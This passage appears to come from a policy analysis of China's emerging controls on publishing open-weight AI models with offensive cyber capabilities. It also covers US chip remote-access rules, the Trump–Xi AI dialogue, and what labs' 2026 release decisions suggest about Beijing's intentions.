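In other assessments from July, RANE puts GLM-5.2 almost level with Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, while Webster, citing the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, says Chinese models were significantly behind in offensive skills. Both can be right, because finding a flaw is only the first step of an attack and a model may be much worse at the later ones. A six-month gap can also be large when the best models improve so quickly.

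Hackers can use a downloaded model such as Kimi against Chinese targets as easily as foreign ones. The Commerce Ministry says the malicious-code technology on its list could help someone attack China's critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and it worries about non-state groups obtaining it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Mythos alarmed Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions.

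A senior engineer at Z.ai was less worried, telling Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computers to run the biggest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has the computers, also has better models. This is a good argument about states, but it is weaker about criminals, because a successful ransomware gang could afford to run Kimi K3. The model needs 24 chips, which would cost $48 an hour at $2 per chip.

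Beijing is probably less worried about dissidents. Webster thinks officials are justifiably confident that they control China's internet, where people have to verify their identity to reach a large audience. The models also have built-in political limits, and the best ones need very expensive hardware.

American officials have even less control over what Chinese labs publish. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI exports exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect. Cheung and Wang found no replacement by August 2026. Washington could ban American companies from using Chinese models, but hackers would ignore the ban. In Hall's article, Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica says that limits on American developers won't stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. American hospitals' safety from hackers therefore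 depends partly on decisions made in Beijing.

### Is closure coming, or has Beijing not decided?

Fedasiuk (2026) says in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay free to download. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published the article on 1 October, two weeks before the draft. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS later described the draft as a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open weights.

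Webster argued in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and security. Xi's Shanghai speech, which many people took as an endorsement of open weights, also called for control. Webster reasoned that Beijing could stop any release, so it must have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable risks.

That inference may give officials too much credit, because it assumes they knew what each model could do before its release. The Commerce Ministry says it introduced registration partly to learn what technology companies want to export. If it needed to ask, no one in government may have closely examined some earlier releases.

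The releases since August can help to test both views.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | By 22 October | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Yes, since early November |
| Qwen4-Max | November | No |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | No release announced |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December | Not yet, but promised within weeks |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December | Yes |

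The first three releases are evidence against the state soon stopping companies from publishing their models. Alibaba and Z.ai both attended the July meetings, and Alibaba still published its largest model the following month. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of Z.ai's new model were available while the ministries were still taking comments. Moonshot then published the strongest open Chinese model so far.

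The evidence from November looks more favourable to Fedasiuk. The two labs that held back their newest models, Alibaba and Z.ai, were both at the July meetings, while Reuters did not name Moonshot or MiniMax among the participants. Officials may have privately asked both companies to be careful. But both also sell API access, and the stricter licences on their previous models show that they had started to care more about revenue. Alibaba had kept Qwen3-Max closed long before the meetings. The evidence covers only two companies over a few weeks, and the commercial explanation is simpler.

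Webster's account better fits the record through early December. Fedasiuk's prediction could still come true, since it has no deadline and a single serious attack using a Chinese model could quickly change minds in Beijing. Catherine Thorbecke takes a middle position in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply but is making clear that it could. The next useful test will be MiniMax M4. If MiniMax hasn't released the model's weights by early 2027, the reason it gives will matter as much as the delay.

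### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Trump and Xi met in the United States in late September. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, Reuters reported. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Caixin listed the AI dialogue among the results, alongside matching tariff cuts and more flights.

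Neither account mentions any limit on publishing weights, and a joint limit was never likely. According to Wallstreetcn, Trump told the UN General Assembly days before the meeting that the United States would encourage AI and not restrict it. Beijing would hardly have given up its most popular AI exports in return for a dialogue.

The incident channel might still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it would not stop an attack. If hackers used Kimi to attack an American power company, Washington could ask Beijing what it knew, and Beijing could explain that Moonshot had no control over the copy they used. The two governments could also use the dialogue to compare tests of models' hacking skills, which would help Beijing decide which models are too risky to publish.

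### The American rule on remote access to chips

Chinese labs have been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in overseas data centres. CNAS reports that the US Commerce Department released a rule to restrict the practice on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres now need licences for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

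Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If these count as its major releases, the next would be due in January 2027 at the current pace, or in July 2027 or later if the gap doubles. The delay could be shorter if Washington grants some licences or Moonshot finds more chips in China.

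The rule could make labs more open or less. A lab with fewer chips for its own API has more reason to let foreign clouds serve its model, which requires giving them the weights. But a lab that can train only one flagship a year also has more reason to withhold the weights so that it can charge everyone who uses the model.

It will also be harder to tell what Beijing is doing. If Chinese labs publish half as many large models in 2027, some people will blame Chinese export controls for a drop that an American rule caused. The share of new flagships with public weights would be a better measure than the number of releases, because a chip shortage delays both open and closed models.

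### What each choice would reveal

If Beijing let labs keep publishing even after its own experts had judged a model dangerous, it would show that officials value openness very highly, but not why. They might want influence abroad, or they might mainly want Chinese factories and ministries to have good models they can run themselves.

Keeping only the few most dangerous models off the internet would be a normal security policy, and most governments would probably understand it. But if Chinese companies could still get the weights while foreigners could not, the motive would more likely be to protect China's technological lead than to prevent attacks, because a model too dangerous to give to a company in Kenya is also too dangerous to give to thousands of private companies in China.

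Beijing could also stop the release of new weights but encourage foreigners to use the same models through Chinese APIs. This would fit the planned-dependence account best, because it would move users from copies that China can't reach to services it can switch off. The October draft already slightly favors this approach, since it requires paperwork to publish a powerful model but not to sell access to it. But Alibaba might choose the same policy to make money. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether the ministry or the company's managers gave the order, and whether the labs objected.

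If Beijing treated countries differently, that would be the clearest sign of statecraft. Yuyuan Tantian describes China's limits as objective and technical, and contrasts them with American rules that divide countries into friends and rivals. Yet the Commerce Ministry promises members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based AI body, "more convenience and support" for exports connected with training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This preference is mild, and it makes no difference to open weights as long as every country can download them.

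The same CCTV account expects officials to use the system to identify and cut off particular transfers that threaten national security. It also expects other countries to take Chinese rules as a reference, which would give Beijing more say in how the world governs technology. These are a commentator's ambitions, not a ministry's instructions. They would look much more like policy if Beijing refused a model to one country during a political dispute and approved it for its neighbours. Under the interim rules companies only have to register, so the ministry has no new AI licences to refuse until the catalogue takes effect.
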